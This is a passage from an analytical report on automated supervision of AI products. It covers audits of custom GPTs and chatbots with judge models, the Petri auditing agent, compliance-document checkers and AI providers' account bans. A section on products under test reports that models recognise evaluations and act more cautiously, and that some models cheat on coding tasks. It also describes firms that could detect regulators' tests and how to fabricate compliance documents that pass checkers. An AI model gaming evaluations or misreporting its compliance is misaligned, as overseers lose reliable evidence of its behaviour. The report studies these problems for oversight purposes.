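Other financial supervisors have experimented with SupTech for about a decade. In a 2022 survey by the Cambridge SupTech Lab, a research group at the University of Cambridge, about seven in ten authorities had some SupTech work under way. That figure includes projects still in development, so it is a poor measure of how many tools supervisors use every day.

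Dirk Broeders and Jermy Prenio interviewed early users for the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, and published the results in 2018. The problems they reported included poor data, too few people with the right skills, and weak support from managers and from the supervisors who were meant to use the tools.

Poor data is a particular problem with small firms, which rarely employ anyone whose main job is regulatory reporting. If a broker enters its income as 80,000 on a form that asks for thousands of pounds, the software reads this as £80 million and flags the broker for extraordinary growth. Larger firms make mistakes too. The FCA fined firms about £14.4 million in 2025/26 for failing to report transactions properly and for weak controls.

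False alerts remain common even when the data is sound. In a 2017 speech, Scott Bauguess, an economist at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said its algorithms were five times better than random at finding language in investment advisers' filings that might merit a referral to enforcement. He added that the models produced false alarms, which expert staff had to examine. If 2% of filings deserved a referral, such a tool would save staff a lot of reading, but about 90% of its flags would be wrong.

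A tool can also work in a pilot and never enter use. Developers often test it on old, cleaned-up cases and are available to fix whatever breaks. For daily use, an authority has to connect the tool to its case records, settle who may see the data, train staff, and persuade supervisors to change how they choose cases. Supervisors who lose time to false alerts may go back to the old method. Prenio returned to this problem in *Peering through the hype* (2024), which examines how far SupTech tools have moved from experiments into supervision.

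An authority that can't build or test a tool has to trust the company that sells it. The FCA has 578 people in data, technology and innovation, about a tenth of its workforce. An AI regulator with 50 employees and the same proportion would have five. Losing two of them could stop a project, much as staff cuts led the IRS to pause support for most of one office's AI projects. Buying a finished product avoids some of this risk, but the vendor may raise its price or replace the underlying model, and the authority might not notice that the error rate has changed. Rathi told financial firms in June to map their dependence on model providers. A regulator that runs its own agents on a purchased model has the same reason to do so, and it should also keep a set of decided cases for retesting the agents after every update.

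## Automated audits of chatbots and compliance documents

The websites that the Financial Conduct Authority scans show most visitors the same text. A chatbot has no fixed text to scan, because its replies depend on what the user types. Software can audit a chatbot by holding a conversation with it, and a second language model, usually called the judge, then decides whether the replies broke a rule. Alternatively, a language model can compare the documents that describe the product with what the law requires.

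Automated conversations with a hiring chatbot might show that it asks women whether they plan to have children. They would not show whether its makers have a procedure for checking their data for bias, but a review of the compliance documents might reveal that they have none.

### Questioning 782 chatbots for ten dollars

OpenAI's GPT Store offers custom GPTs, chatbots that anyone can build by writing instructions for one of OpenAI's models, uploading files or connecting outside services. The builders don't have to train a model, so they resemble the long tail of small deployers. OpenAI's software and staff review each GPT before publication. To see what got past that review, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested GPTs against three of OpenAI's rules: the bans on GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, on violating other people's privacy, and on academic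 dishonesty.

The researchers' software searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", and collected 821 GPTs in under 25 minutes. Some had no description and others failed for technical reasons, which left 782. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read each GPT's title and description and wrote ten test prompts for it. The main study used only the five direct requests for something a rule might forbid, such as instructions for creating a tool that monitors someone's online activity without their consent.

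OpenAI provides no API for custom GPTs, so the software typed the prompts into the ChatGPT website through an automated browser. The site allowed 50 messages every three hours. At that rate, one account would need nearly ten days to ask all 782 GPTs five questions each.

GPT-4o also judged the replies. OpenAI's rules are short and vague, so the researchers first expanded each one into a list of specific violations, such as completing an exam for a student. The judge compared every reply with the list. A GPT was classed as non-compliant if even one of its five replies contained a violation.

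By this standard, 459 of the GPTs (58.7%) broke a rule. The share was 98% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. These figures don't describe the store as a whole, because a search for "girlfriend", for example, finds the GPTs most likely to break a ban on virtual girlfriends.

The evaluation cost $10.06 in model fees, or about 1.3 cents per GPT. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that five minutes of a human moderator's time would cost about $1.25, roughly a hundred times as much. At 1.3 cents each, testing the 100,000 deployers in the earlier example would cost about $1,300.

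The judge's accuracy is less certain than its price. Three of the researchers first labelled 30 replies independently. They agreed well about replies to direct requests, but hardly better than chance when the prompt put the request in a story, such as one about a character who impersonates a bank. The researchers therefore left such prompts out of the main study. One person then labelled 40 replies to direct requests, and the judge matched the person's label on 39 of them (97.5%). With a sample that small, the judge's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 87% to over 99%.

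Small error rates also add up when one flagged reply is enough to fail a product. If a judge wrongly flags 2.5% of acceptable replies, and its mistakes are independent, it will fail about 12% of fully compliant GPTs after five replies each. At an error rate of 10%, it will fail 41%.

The researchers also sent the same prompts to plain GPT-4, and got usable results for 688 of the GPTs. GPT-4 failed on 53% of these sets of prompts. When a custom GPT had failed, GPT-4 also failed in 91% of cases, so the builder had usually not introduced the fault. One popular GPT, advertised as a tool for searching and summarizing documents, wrote a complete university essay when asked. Its builder could add an instruction against this, but OpenAI could fix it for every builder at once by changing the model. Romantic GPTs were a partial exception, because several builders had clearly set theirs up to act as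 partners, and some had added links to similar services elsewhere.

A test that the unmodified model fails half the time may also be too strict. It measures whether a chatbot will break a rule when somebody asks it to, not whether it does so in normal use.

The tests took little money and almost no labour, but the findings stalled at the reporting stage. The researchers e-mailed their evidence to OpenAI, which replied five days later and asked them to report each GPT separately through a public form. Two weeks after that exchange, seven of the reported GPTs had disappeared from the store.

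### Auditing agents that hold longer conversations

A test of five separate questions won't expose a fault that appears only after twenty messages. Petri, an open-source auditing agent, can look for such faults. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. The UK's AI Security Institute uses Petri to study whether models would sabotage AI research.

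A Petri audit starts from a "seed", a short description of the situation to test. An auditor model invents a user and a setting, then talks to the target for up to 30 turns. If the target tries to use a tool, such as a database, the auditor makes up the result. If the target refuses, the auditor can go back and try another approach. A judge model then scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions and cites the messages that support each score.

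Petri was built to study models, but users can write their own seeds and scoring rules. For the hiring chatbot, a seed might describe an applicant who mentions halfway through the interview that she is pregnant. The judge could then score whether the chatbot's questions changed.

According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, running the full set of more than 170 seeds typically takes a few hours and "a non-trivial API spend", but the guide gives no dollar figure. A full run can involve up to 5,100 turns, compared with five messages per chatbot in the GPT Store study, and the auditor rereads the conversation at every turn. An authority with thousands of products to check would have to pick a few seeds that match its own rules. The project page of *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework* reports a cost per run about 1.7 times lower than Petri's, which would help a little.

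Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* warns that judges are not perfectly calibrated and advises users to look at differences between runs rather than at absolute scores. Such comparisons help a developer who wants to know whether a new version is worse than the last, but they are less useful to a regulator, because a chatbot that discriminates is breaking the law even if it scores better than its competitors.

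*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what an automated auditor brings out of a model can depend on the context the auditor receives. An authority that wants to treat firms equally would therefore need to give its auditor the same kinds of background material about each firm.

### Five judges and the same replies

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They used language models to invent 30 companies with 882 rules in total, and to write 900 customer requests that each involved at least two rules. In one example, a customer with diabetes asks about lunch options. The chatbot may describe ingredients but may not give personal medical advice, so a good reply should do only the first.

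Nine models played the companies' chatbots, and the judge found 33.1% of their replies wrong. Most of the difficulty came from combining rules. Five of the models had an error rate of 31% on requests that combined rules, but 3% on simpler versions that tested one rule at a time. An audit that checks one rule per question, as the GPT Store study did, could therefore pass a chatbot that often fails in practice. Human reviewers of 1,000 real exchanges with one company's chatbots found that 48% of requests involved more than one rule, and that these requests accounted for 79% of the errors.

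To check the judges, the researchers had people label 200 replies as right or wrong. Five models then each judged the same 2,700 replies, which were the nine chatbots' answers to 300 of the requests. The last column of the table corrects for each judge's known mistakes.

| Judge | Right replies it flagged | Wrong replies it missed | Replies it called wrong | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
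| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.7% | 30.4% | 32.6% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.4% | 27.8% | 33.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.8% | 13.9% | 46.2% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.4% | 16.5% | 55.1% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 0% | 69.7% | 45% |

The chatbots' measured error rate was either a third or more than two-thirds, depending on the judge. An authority would be badly mistaken to publish either figure as the industry's violation rate.

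The correction uses each judge's error rates on the human-labelled set to estimate the share of all replies that are wrong. GPT-5.5 caught every wrong reply in that set, but it also flagged 44.7% of the right ones. It flagged about 70% of all replies, which is the expected share if 45% are wrong, since it would flag those plus 44.7% of the other 55%. Four of the five corrected estimates fall between 43% and 46%. The method assumes that each judge made mistakes at the same rate on both sets of replies. If that is roughly true, an authority can estimate how common violations are even with a poor judge, provided people first label a few hundred replies.

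The correction doesn't show which replies were wrong. In the 1,000 real exchanges, 174 replies were wrong. At the error rates in the table, GPT-5.5 would flag all 174 along with 369 good ones. Claude Opus 4.7 would flag about 145 replies, 126 of them wrong, and miss the other 48 wrong ones. Neither judge meets both of the 1% error limits in O'Keefe and Frazier's proposed law. Claude would be the better choice if each flag led to a letter to the firm, and GPT-5.5 would be better if missing a violation were very dangerous and staff had time to read hundreds of false alarms.

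The judges agreed much more on which chatbots were worst. When Liu and colleagues changed the judge, no chatbot moved more than three places in the ranking of nine, which supports Meridian Labs' advice to rely on comparisons.

Judges also need precise instructions. In the main study, each request came with a list of what the reply had to include and avoid. When Gemini 3 Flash received the company's whole rulebook instead, it missed 74% of the wrong replies. A regulator therefore has to work out beforehand what a lawful reply to each test would look like, rather than just give a model the AI Act and a transcript. A mistake at that stage would affect every firm tested.

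The researchers also tried their method on public chatbots run for Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, and judged 44 of 90 replies wrong. They designed the questions to be hard, so residents with ordinary questions probably get better answers.

### Products that behave differently under test

An audit is useful only if the product behaves the same way for the auditor as for a customer. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) notes that many capable models can recognize a test and may then act more cautiously, which would make them look safer than they are. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which certain models voiced suspicion of a test in 17% to 21% of audits. Other models may suspect a test without mentioning it.

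Researchers measure how realistic an audit looks with a "realism win rate". They show a model one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and ask which looks more real. If the model couldn't tell them apart, the audit would win half the time. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports that giving the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The tested models cheated on coding tasks about as often in the more realistic audits, which is some evidence that the less realistic ones had not been misleading about cheating.

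Ahlqvist and colleagues had a copy of the target model criticize each of the auditor's messages before the auditor sent it. The win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The method used about as much computing as extending an audit from 30 turns to 235.

In more realistic audits, Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work that it had refused in blunter versions of the same scenario. GPT-5.5's behaviour looked less concerning, partly because these audits left out the dramatic situations in which it had taken drastic action. An artificial test can therefore make a product look better or worse than it is. In a simpler example of this problem from the GPT Store study, one GPT refused to help build a monitoring tool when told that the target had not consented, but helped when the prompt left that out.

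Ahlqvist and colleagues think current models rarely game their evaluations, so for now a small deployer's own conduct is probably a bigger risk than its model's. If an authority's tests all come from one account, or always use the same questions, a firm can detect them and switch its chatbot to stricter settings. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, using software that detected emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them.

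An authority could make cheating harder by testing as an ordinary customer, as Rodriguez and colleagues did. With the hiring chatbot, that means sending invented applicants to real employers, which wastes recruiters' time. As a compromise, the authority could run most tests on a copy the firm supplies and repeat a few covertly on a customer's website. If the two sets of results differed by more than chance would explain, the authority would have a good reason to investigate.

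Audits could also start from real conversations and continue them, as *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) does with user sessions. A regulator with the power to demand records could do the same with past job interviews, once someone had removed the applicants' personal details.

### Comparing documents with the law

Compliance with some legal duties can't be judged from a chatbot's conversations. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, govern their data and keep records, and an inspector normally checks this by reading technical documentation. *AIReg-Bench* tests whether language models could check compliance in the same way.

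Hardly any firms publish their technical documentation, so the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 120 extracts for AI systems it invented. The systems covered eight high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, and each extract addressed one of five articles of the Act. The researchers steered a third of the extracts towards compliance and the rest towards a violation.

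Six people with legal training, some of them still students, graded the extracts, with three graders for each extract. They scored the probability that the system complied from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. One extract about credit scoring received a 1 and two 5s. One grader was consistently harsher than the others and another was consistently more lenient. Removing both would have raised agreement to 0.786.

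Ten language models then graded the same extracts. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the graders' median, with agreement of 0.863 on a similar scale, and was within one point of it on 113 of the 120 extracts. One point is a generous margin on a five-point scale, since a program that always answered 3 would come within a point of 54% of the individual human scores. Gemini's result is still good, and far better than such a program could manage.

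The weakest model, o3-mini, had an agreement of 0.624, and nearly all its mistakes favoured the firms. It scored 54% of the extracts higher than the human median and only 2% lower. An authority that used it would let many violators pass. GPT-4o was also lenient. Telling it to be harsh and critical reduced its bias but made it do worse on the other three measures.

The February 2026 version of the benchmark covers models released up to 2025, the latest including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Current models are much stronger and would probably score higher. But a regulator would learn less from a higher score than it might expect, because the benchmark compares models with the median opinion of three people who often disagreed. When qualified readers give the same document a 1 and a 5, a better model can't settle what the law requires.

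*AIReg-Bench* doesn't report what an assessment by a language model costs, but *PASTA*, a research tool for developers without legal training, does. The developer fills in a standard description of the AI system, which took 12 test users an average of 28 minutes. A language model then compares the description with five laws and bills, including the AI Act, the GDPR and a Canadian bill that never passed. To save money, the tool divides the laws into sections and skips the sections that don't apply. The comparison takes under two minutes and costs about $3.

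At the €30 an hour used earlier, the 28 minutes the developer spends filling in the form cost €14, several times as much as the analysis. Both costs are tiny compared with the estimates of up to €7,500 for a manual assessment. But this comparison makes the software look better than it is, because a manual assessor can inspect the product and question its makers, while *PASTA* analyses only what the developer wrote.

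*PASTA*'s violation scores had a correlation of 0.63 with those of human experts, and its judgements of which provisions were relevant had a correlation of 0.76 with the experts' judgements. That is probably good enough to show a five-person firm where its problems are likely to be, but it isn't good enough to justify a fine.

### The checkers that small firms can find online

A small firm that searches the web for help will mostly find simpler tools that don't use AI. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 checkers and selected 12 that were public, reasonably popular and based on the final text of the Act. Only two of the 12 used AI. Eight were questionnaires, including one from the European Commission. One of the 12 had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

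The researchers ran six fictional cases through the eight questionnaires and studied the resulting 48 reports. One case was a company that provides CV-screening software, which is similar to the hiring chatbot. Most reports stated a risk level and listed some duties. But many didn't establish the user's role under the Act, even though the duties depend on it. An employer that uses the hiring chatbot could therefore get a list of duties that belong to the chatbot's maker.

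The checkers were most consistent about which risk class a system belongs to. They covered data governance, cybersecurity and the assessment of effects on fundamental rights less thoroughly. In their recommendations, they often repeated the law's wording without giving the firm next steps. Tao and colleagues conclude that the tools are useful only for early orientation and may create "a false sense of compliance".

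An authority could improve this cheaply by publishing a good checker of its own and a set of example cases with correct answers. Other toolmakers could test their products on the examples. A firm that relied on a wrong answer from the official checker would have a strong argument against being fined, so the authority would have a reason to be careful about what it promises the checker can do.

### False documents, hidden uses and legal findings

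Compliance documents can be untrue, and the 120 extracts in *AIReg-Bench* show how easy it has become to write convincing false ones. A cheap model wrote them about systems that did not exist, and legal graders gave them a median plausibility rating of 4 out of 5. A dishonest firm could produce similar documents for its real product, run them through a checker, and rewrite whatever failed until everything passed, without making the product any safer. *AIReg-Bench* warns that developers might manipulate documentation in this way.

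Danish taxpayers did most of their evading on self-reported income, and technical documentation is also self-reported. AI firms have a similar incentive to misreport, so a regulator should look for ways to check a firm's statements against something the firm didn't write. If the hiring company says it records every score, an official can ask for the records from a particular day. If it says the chatbot never asks about family plans, a behavioural audit can test that in a few minutes.

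Talking to a chatbot doesn't reveal how an employer uses its output. An auditor posing as a job applicant can see the questions but may never see the score, and can't see how much weight the employer gives it. That weight can determine whether New York City's law applies, so an official would still have to ask each employer about it and find a way to check the answer.

A tool's agreement with human graders does not establish that anyone broke the law. In the GPT Store study, the automated judge applied the researchers' expanded version of OpenAI's rules, and the researchers accept that OpenAI has the final say on what its rules mean. The *AIReg-Bench* graders worked with a statute that no court had interpreted. A legal finding requires an official to settle what the rule means, hear the firm's side and give reasons that a court can review.

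Behavioural audits produce unusually good evidence for that process, because a firm accused on the basis of one can read the exact prompts and replies and try the prompts again. Robodebt recipients had to guess how the software had arrived at their debt. Chatbots don't always give the same answer twice, so the authority should repeat each test several times before accusing a firm, and tell the firm how often the bad reply appeared.

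### Deciding where a human looks first

A cheap test can help officials decide which firms to examine first, even if it is not yet accurate enough to support a penalty. Anthropic designed Petri for a similar purpose. According to the company's description of the original release, the judge's scores surface the most concerning conversations for researchers to read.

Suppose an authority oversees 100,000 deployers, 2,000 of which break a rule, and has enough staff to examine 1,000 a year. If it picks them at random, it will find about 20 violators. If it picks them at random from those flagged by the hypothetical tool described earlier, which flags 95% of violators and 5% of other firms, it will find about 280.

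Even a test that catches only 60% of violators and wrongly flags 30% of compliant firms would help officials find about 39 violators, nearly twice as many as random selection would. But fining firms based on its flags alone would be a serious mistake, because 96% of the flagged firms would be compliant.

Compliant firms also benefit from better selection if the number of examinations stays the same. About 720 of them would face an examination with the better tool, compared with 980 under random selection. They lose this benefit if the authority responds to easily produced flags by sending many more demands for information, as the Australian government did under Robodebt.

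The authority could also audit in stages. It could ask all 100,000 products a few questions, which would cost about $1,300 at the GPT Store study's price, and then run longer Petri-style conversations with the 6,800 that the first test flags. If the second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, 2,050 products would remain flagged, 88% of them correctly. Examining these at ten hours each would take 20,500 hours instead of 68,000. However, the two tests together would miss 195 violators, compared with 100 for the first test alone.

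If the same model judged both stages, its mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because a judge that misreads a rule in a short exchange is likely to misread it in a long one. The authority could reduce this problem by using a different company's model for the second stage, or by having officials label a few hundred replies from each stage. The labels would also show whether its judge was more like Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

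## Model providers that monitor and ban their customers

A regulator that audits a chatbot has to find it and then invent conversations to have with it. The company that supplies the underlying model doesn't need to do either, because it processes every real conversation. Model providers already search these conversations for misuse and close the accounts responsible. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and publishes the most useful figures, closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

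### What the provider of a hiring chatbot's model can see

Suppose the five-person hiring firm builds its chatbot on Claude. It opens an API account with an e-mail address and a payment card, so Anthropic has some idea who the customer is. Each time an applicant answers a question, the firm's software sends Anthropic a request. The request typically contains the firm's standing instructions to the model, such as "score each answer from 0 to 100", the conversation so far, and perhaps the applicant's CV. Claude returns the next question or the score.

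Anthropic knows much less about what happens outside those requests. They all come from the firm's server, so Anthropic may not know who the applicant is or which employer is hiring. It can't tell whether the employer rejected everyone who scored below 60 or ignored the scores. The firm could also use Claude for the questions and another company's model for the scoring, and then neither provider would see the whole process. If the firm bought its access through a cloud company or a reseller, that company, rather than Anthropic, may hold the firm's name and payment details.

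These gaps make it hard for Anthropic to enforce some of its rules. Under its *Usage Policy*, a qualified person must meaningfully review a high-risk recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. Decisions about jobs count as high-risk, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic might find the disclosure in the chatbot's opening message, but it cannot see whether a recruiter thought about a score or just accepted it.

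### From a flagged message to a closed account

Anthropic detects most kinds of misuse with classifiers, which are Claude models instructed or trained to recognize a particular kind of violation. It can run several at once during a conversation, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Some safeguards also block an answer immediately, though under the policy a block doesn't by itself mean that the customer broke a rule.

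Anthropic's help page *Safeguards warnings and appeal* links warnings for API customers to "ongoing thresholds" of violations across the whole account but doesn't give the thresholds. Whether they are based on the number of flags or the share of interviews flagged could matter a lot to a deployer. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one interview in 1,000. A chatbot that conducts 50,000 interviews a month would collect about 50 false flags, while one that conducts 500 would usually collect none. The first chatbot's deployer would exceed a threshold of 20 flags a month just because of its volume. A threshold based on the share of flagged interviews would avoid this, but a large deployer could then hide a few serious violations among thousands of harmless conversations.

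Under the usage policy that took effect on 12 November 2026, if Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer, slow, limit or suspend its access, or close the account. According to Rijo's comparison, the previous policy allowed Anthropic to act if it "learned" of a violation and did not mention warnings or limits. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. The change from "learned" to "suspect" looks more significant, because a customer who did nothing wrong will find it harder to argue that Anthropic broke its own policy. The milder sanctions could partly make up for this if Anthropic tries them first.

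It isn't clear how often a person reviews a case before the ban. In a letter quoted in Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), Anthropic told a user that automated systems had detected "a large number of signals" and that its team had reviewed them. Spending one minute on each of the 11.4 million bans would take 190,000 hours, or 190 people working full-time for six months. Ten minutes each would take 1,900 people over the same period. Staff can close thousands of linked accounts after a single investigation, but software probably decides many of the remaining cases with little human involvement.

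A banned user can log in and appeal through a form. If Anthropic has paused an entire organisation, its members can click a button to request a review. Anthropic's help page warns that replies are taking longer than normal.

### How many bans were mistakes

Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024. The later figures come from its August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 updates. The last two columns are calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

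| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

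Anthropic's bans rose about eightfold in the last period, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to correct them. Some reversals may also concern appeals from an earlier period.

The rise in bans is hard to interpret too. Anthropic was growing very quickly, with revenue in the third quarter of 2026 about 12 times that of a year earlier. The company may also have started counting more kinds of ban. Its first two updates mention only violations of the Usage Policy, while the later ones add its commercial and consumer terms and its rules on supported countries. Anthropic doesn't break the totals down by reason or type of customer, and each banned account counts equally, whether it is one of a spammer's many accounts or a hospital's only one.

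Most of these accounts probably don't belong to deployers. Sacra, an investor research firm, reports that about 40 million smaller customers provided 26% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. That is about $230 each, which is more typical of a personal subscription than of a business running a product on Claude. Even a notice that mentions an organisation may concern one person. hugodaniel's *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file* describes a subscriber who used Claude for personal projects and got an error message saying that "this organization" had been disabled.

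The 10.6% is not Anthropic's false positive rate, which can't be calculated without the number of rule-abiding accounts. The share of bans that were wrong can't be worked out from the appeals either, because a wrongly banned company has a strong reason to appeal, while someone with a free account may just open another. Offenders may also appeal, since they have nothing to lose.

If Anthropic reversed every mistaken ban, 42,000 of its 11.4 million bans were wrong, or 0.4%. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million were wrong. Assuming 40 million accounts followed the rules, the false positive rate would be about 0.1% in the first case and 3% in the second. The true rate could lie outside this range because Anthropic judges its own mistakes. In Michigan, reviewers overturned nearly 70% of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

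An independent reviewer could estimate the share of bans that are wrong much more accurately by examining 400 bans chosen at random. If 40 were wrong, the share for all bans would probably be between 7% and 13%. The reviewer would need a separate sample of business accounts, since the main one may include very few.

OpenAI has published counts of its child-safety reports and case studies of groups whose accounts it banned, including influence operations and scams. The case studies show what a provider can detect, but they don't include the totals needed to calculate the rates above. Google's customers have also complained about suspensions. In *Antigravity / Gemini Code Assist Disabled (403 ToS Violation)*, a thread on a Google developer forum, one user describes losing access to Google's AI coding tools in early March 2026 and still being locked out in April after several appeals.

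### Companies that lost access without an explanation

In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Belo's technology chief said the company had no idea which rule it had broken, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude shut down firm without explanation, claims CTO and issues warning*. Staff lost their conversation histories and the connections between Claude and their other software. Anthropic later restored the accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that the only apparent explanation was a false positive, probably from an automated system. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), also treats the suspension as a mistake.

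An employee of an agricultural technology company describes a similar experience on Hacker News. According to alpinisme, in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, about 70 people woke up to e-mails saying that Anthropic had suspended their accounts. They wondered whether conversations about fertilizer had caused the suspensions, and a day and a half later they still had no answer to their appeal. The company's separate API account kept working, and the company received a renewal bill for it, but the administrators couldn't log in to check usage or payments. If this happened to the hiring firm, its chatbot would keep interviewing applicants while nobody at the firm could see how much the chatbot was costing.

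alpinisme also points out that one incompetent or disgruntled employee could cost a whole company its access. Deployers face a further risk from strangers, because an applicant could type forbidden requests into the hiring chatbot until the firm's account crossed a threshold.

Both accounts come from the customers, and both companies mainly lost tools that their own staff used. Losing the API would be worse for a small deployer. The five-person firm in the earlier example ran out of money about 40 days after losing its only product. It could switch to another provider's model, but it would have to retest the chatbot, because a different model may score the same applicants differently.

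### Identity checks

Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in 2026. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that users worried the company would keep their data and use it for other purposes. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic hasn't said how many users will face a check.

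Businesses have to provide more than individuals do. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks an organisation for its legal name, address and registration number, and asks its representative for a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. Persona, a verification company, holds the images. Anthropic can look at them when necessary, such as to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them or train its models on them.

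The checks should make it harder for a banned customer to return under another name. They also help Anthropic enforce its geographical restrictions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that these restrictions also exclude a company based in a supported country if its owners control it from an unsupported one, such as China.

They may also create new errors. Meduza reports that users complained Anthropic banned them immediately after they uploaded Russian passports. One lived in New Zealand, where Claude is officially available, and Anthropic's published rules restrict the countries where Claude can be used, not users' nationalities. Anthropic had not commented, and the reason for the bans was unclear. If software treated the passport as proof of where its holder lived, it made the same kind of mistake as HMRC, which took a missing return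 flight as proof that a family had emigrated.

### The case for making providers report

The strongest reason to involve providers is that they have customer lists and can now link some of those customers to business registration numbers. An authority could match the numbers against the company register in an afternoon, and would find even firms that have never heard of the AI Act.

Providers can also compare customers' accounts. Anthropic reports that propagandists working for governments, as well as some private companies, have used Claude to operate groups of fake accounts and websites that posed as news outlets. A regulator testing one website at a time could easily miss the connection between them.

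Child protection offers a precedent. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, in which software compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with the fingerprints of known illegal images. Like the IRS comparing a tax return with a bank's report, this works well because the software only has to find a match. The same method can't detect unlawful job interviews, because there is no database of known examples to compare them with.

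The American law also requires services to report what they find without requiring them to look. A broader duty should avoid this gap, because a provider that had to report every suspicious deployer it noticed could reduce its reporting work by monitoring less.

How well reporting by providers works depends largely on what they have to report. Tax authorities get good results from third-party reports of plain facts, such as wages. A comparable report on the hiring firm would include its name and registration number, that it uses the model for recruitment, and roughly how many requests it sends. The firm could declare its purpose when it opened the account, and the provider's software could check the declaration against the instructions the firm gives the model.

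Reports of suspected violations would be much harder to use. Banks must report suspicious transactions and tend to report too many, because they risk a penalty for missing a case but rarely for reporting one needlessly. If one in 100 of Anthropic's bans concerned a business, and the company reported each of those to an authority, the authority would receive 114,000 reports in six months. At ten hours per report, 570 supervisors would need a year to investigate them. An authority would do better to start with the customer list and choose which firms to test.

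### Whether a provider's reports would be reliable

A provider that reports a customer may lose that customer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator in October before a planned share sale, gives some idea of the money involved. From January to September 2026, by the company's own estimate, between 5% and 7% of its revenue came from customers who broke its rules, as EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) cites an amended filing that puts total revenue for those months at $33.242 billion, so these customers paid Anthropic an estimated $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

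The estimate covers what Anthropic earned from these customers before it limited or ended their access, so it doesn't show that Anthropic knowingly tolerated them. The filing doesn't identify the customers or give the number of deployers among them. Anthropic also expanded its enforcement in August and September and warned investors that this might slow its growth. But any provider earns money from a violator until it discovers the violation, so it has a financial reason not to search too hard.

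Providers have less incentive to investigate small customers before banning them. Sacra counts more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in a year, and together they provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $2.2 million each. The average smaller customer spent about $230. Ten hours of investigation at the €30 an hour used earlier costs €300, so it would be cheaper for Anthropic to ban an innocent small customer than to investigate properly. Anthropic can easily afford to investigate a customer that pays millions, and would lose a lot by banning it. A regulator that relied on providers' bans would probably hear about too many small firms and too few large ones.

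A ban is also weak evidence that anyone broke the law. Anthropic's policy forbids erotic chats, which are legal for adults in many countries, and training other AI models on Claude's answers without permission. The company can change these rules at any time. Rijo reports that in November the company dropped a ban on targeting voters with personalized campaign messages and removed automatically generated news from its list of high-risk uses. Anthropic also reserves the right to agree on different restrictions with some government customers. A legislature might reasonably make the same choices, but it would have to debate them in public.

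The reverse problem is at least as serious for the hiring chatbot. An employer could use the chatbot's scores unlawfully without giving the provider a reason to ban it, because the provider doesn't see the hiring decisions.

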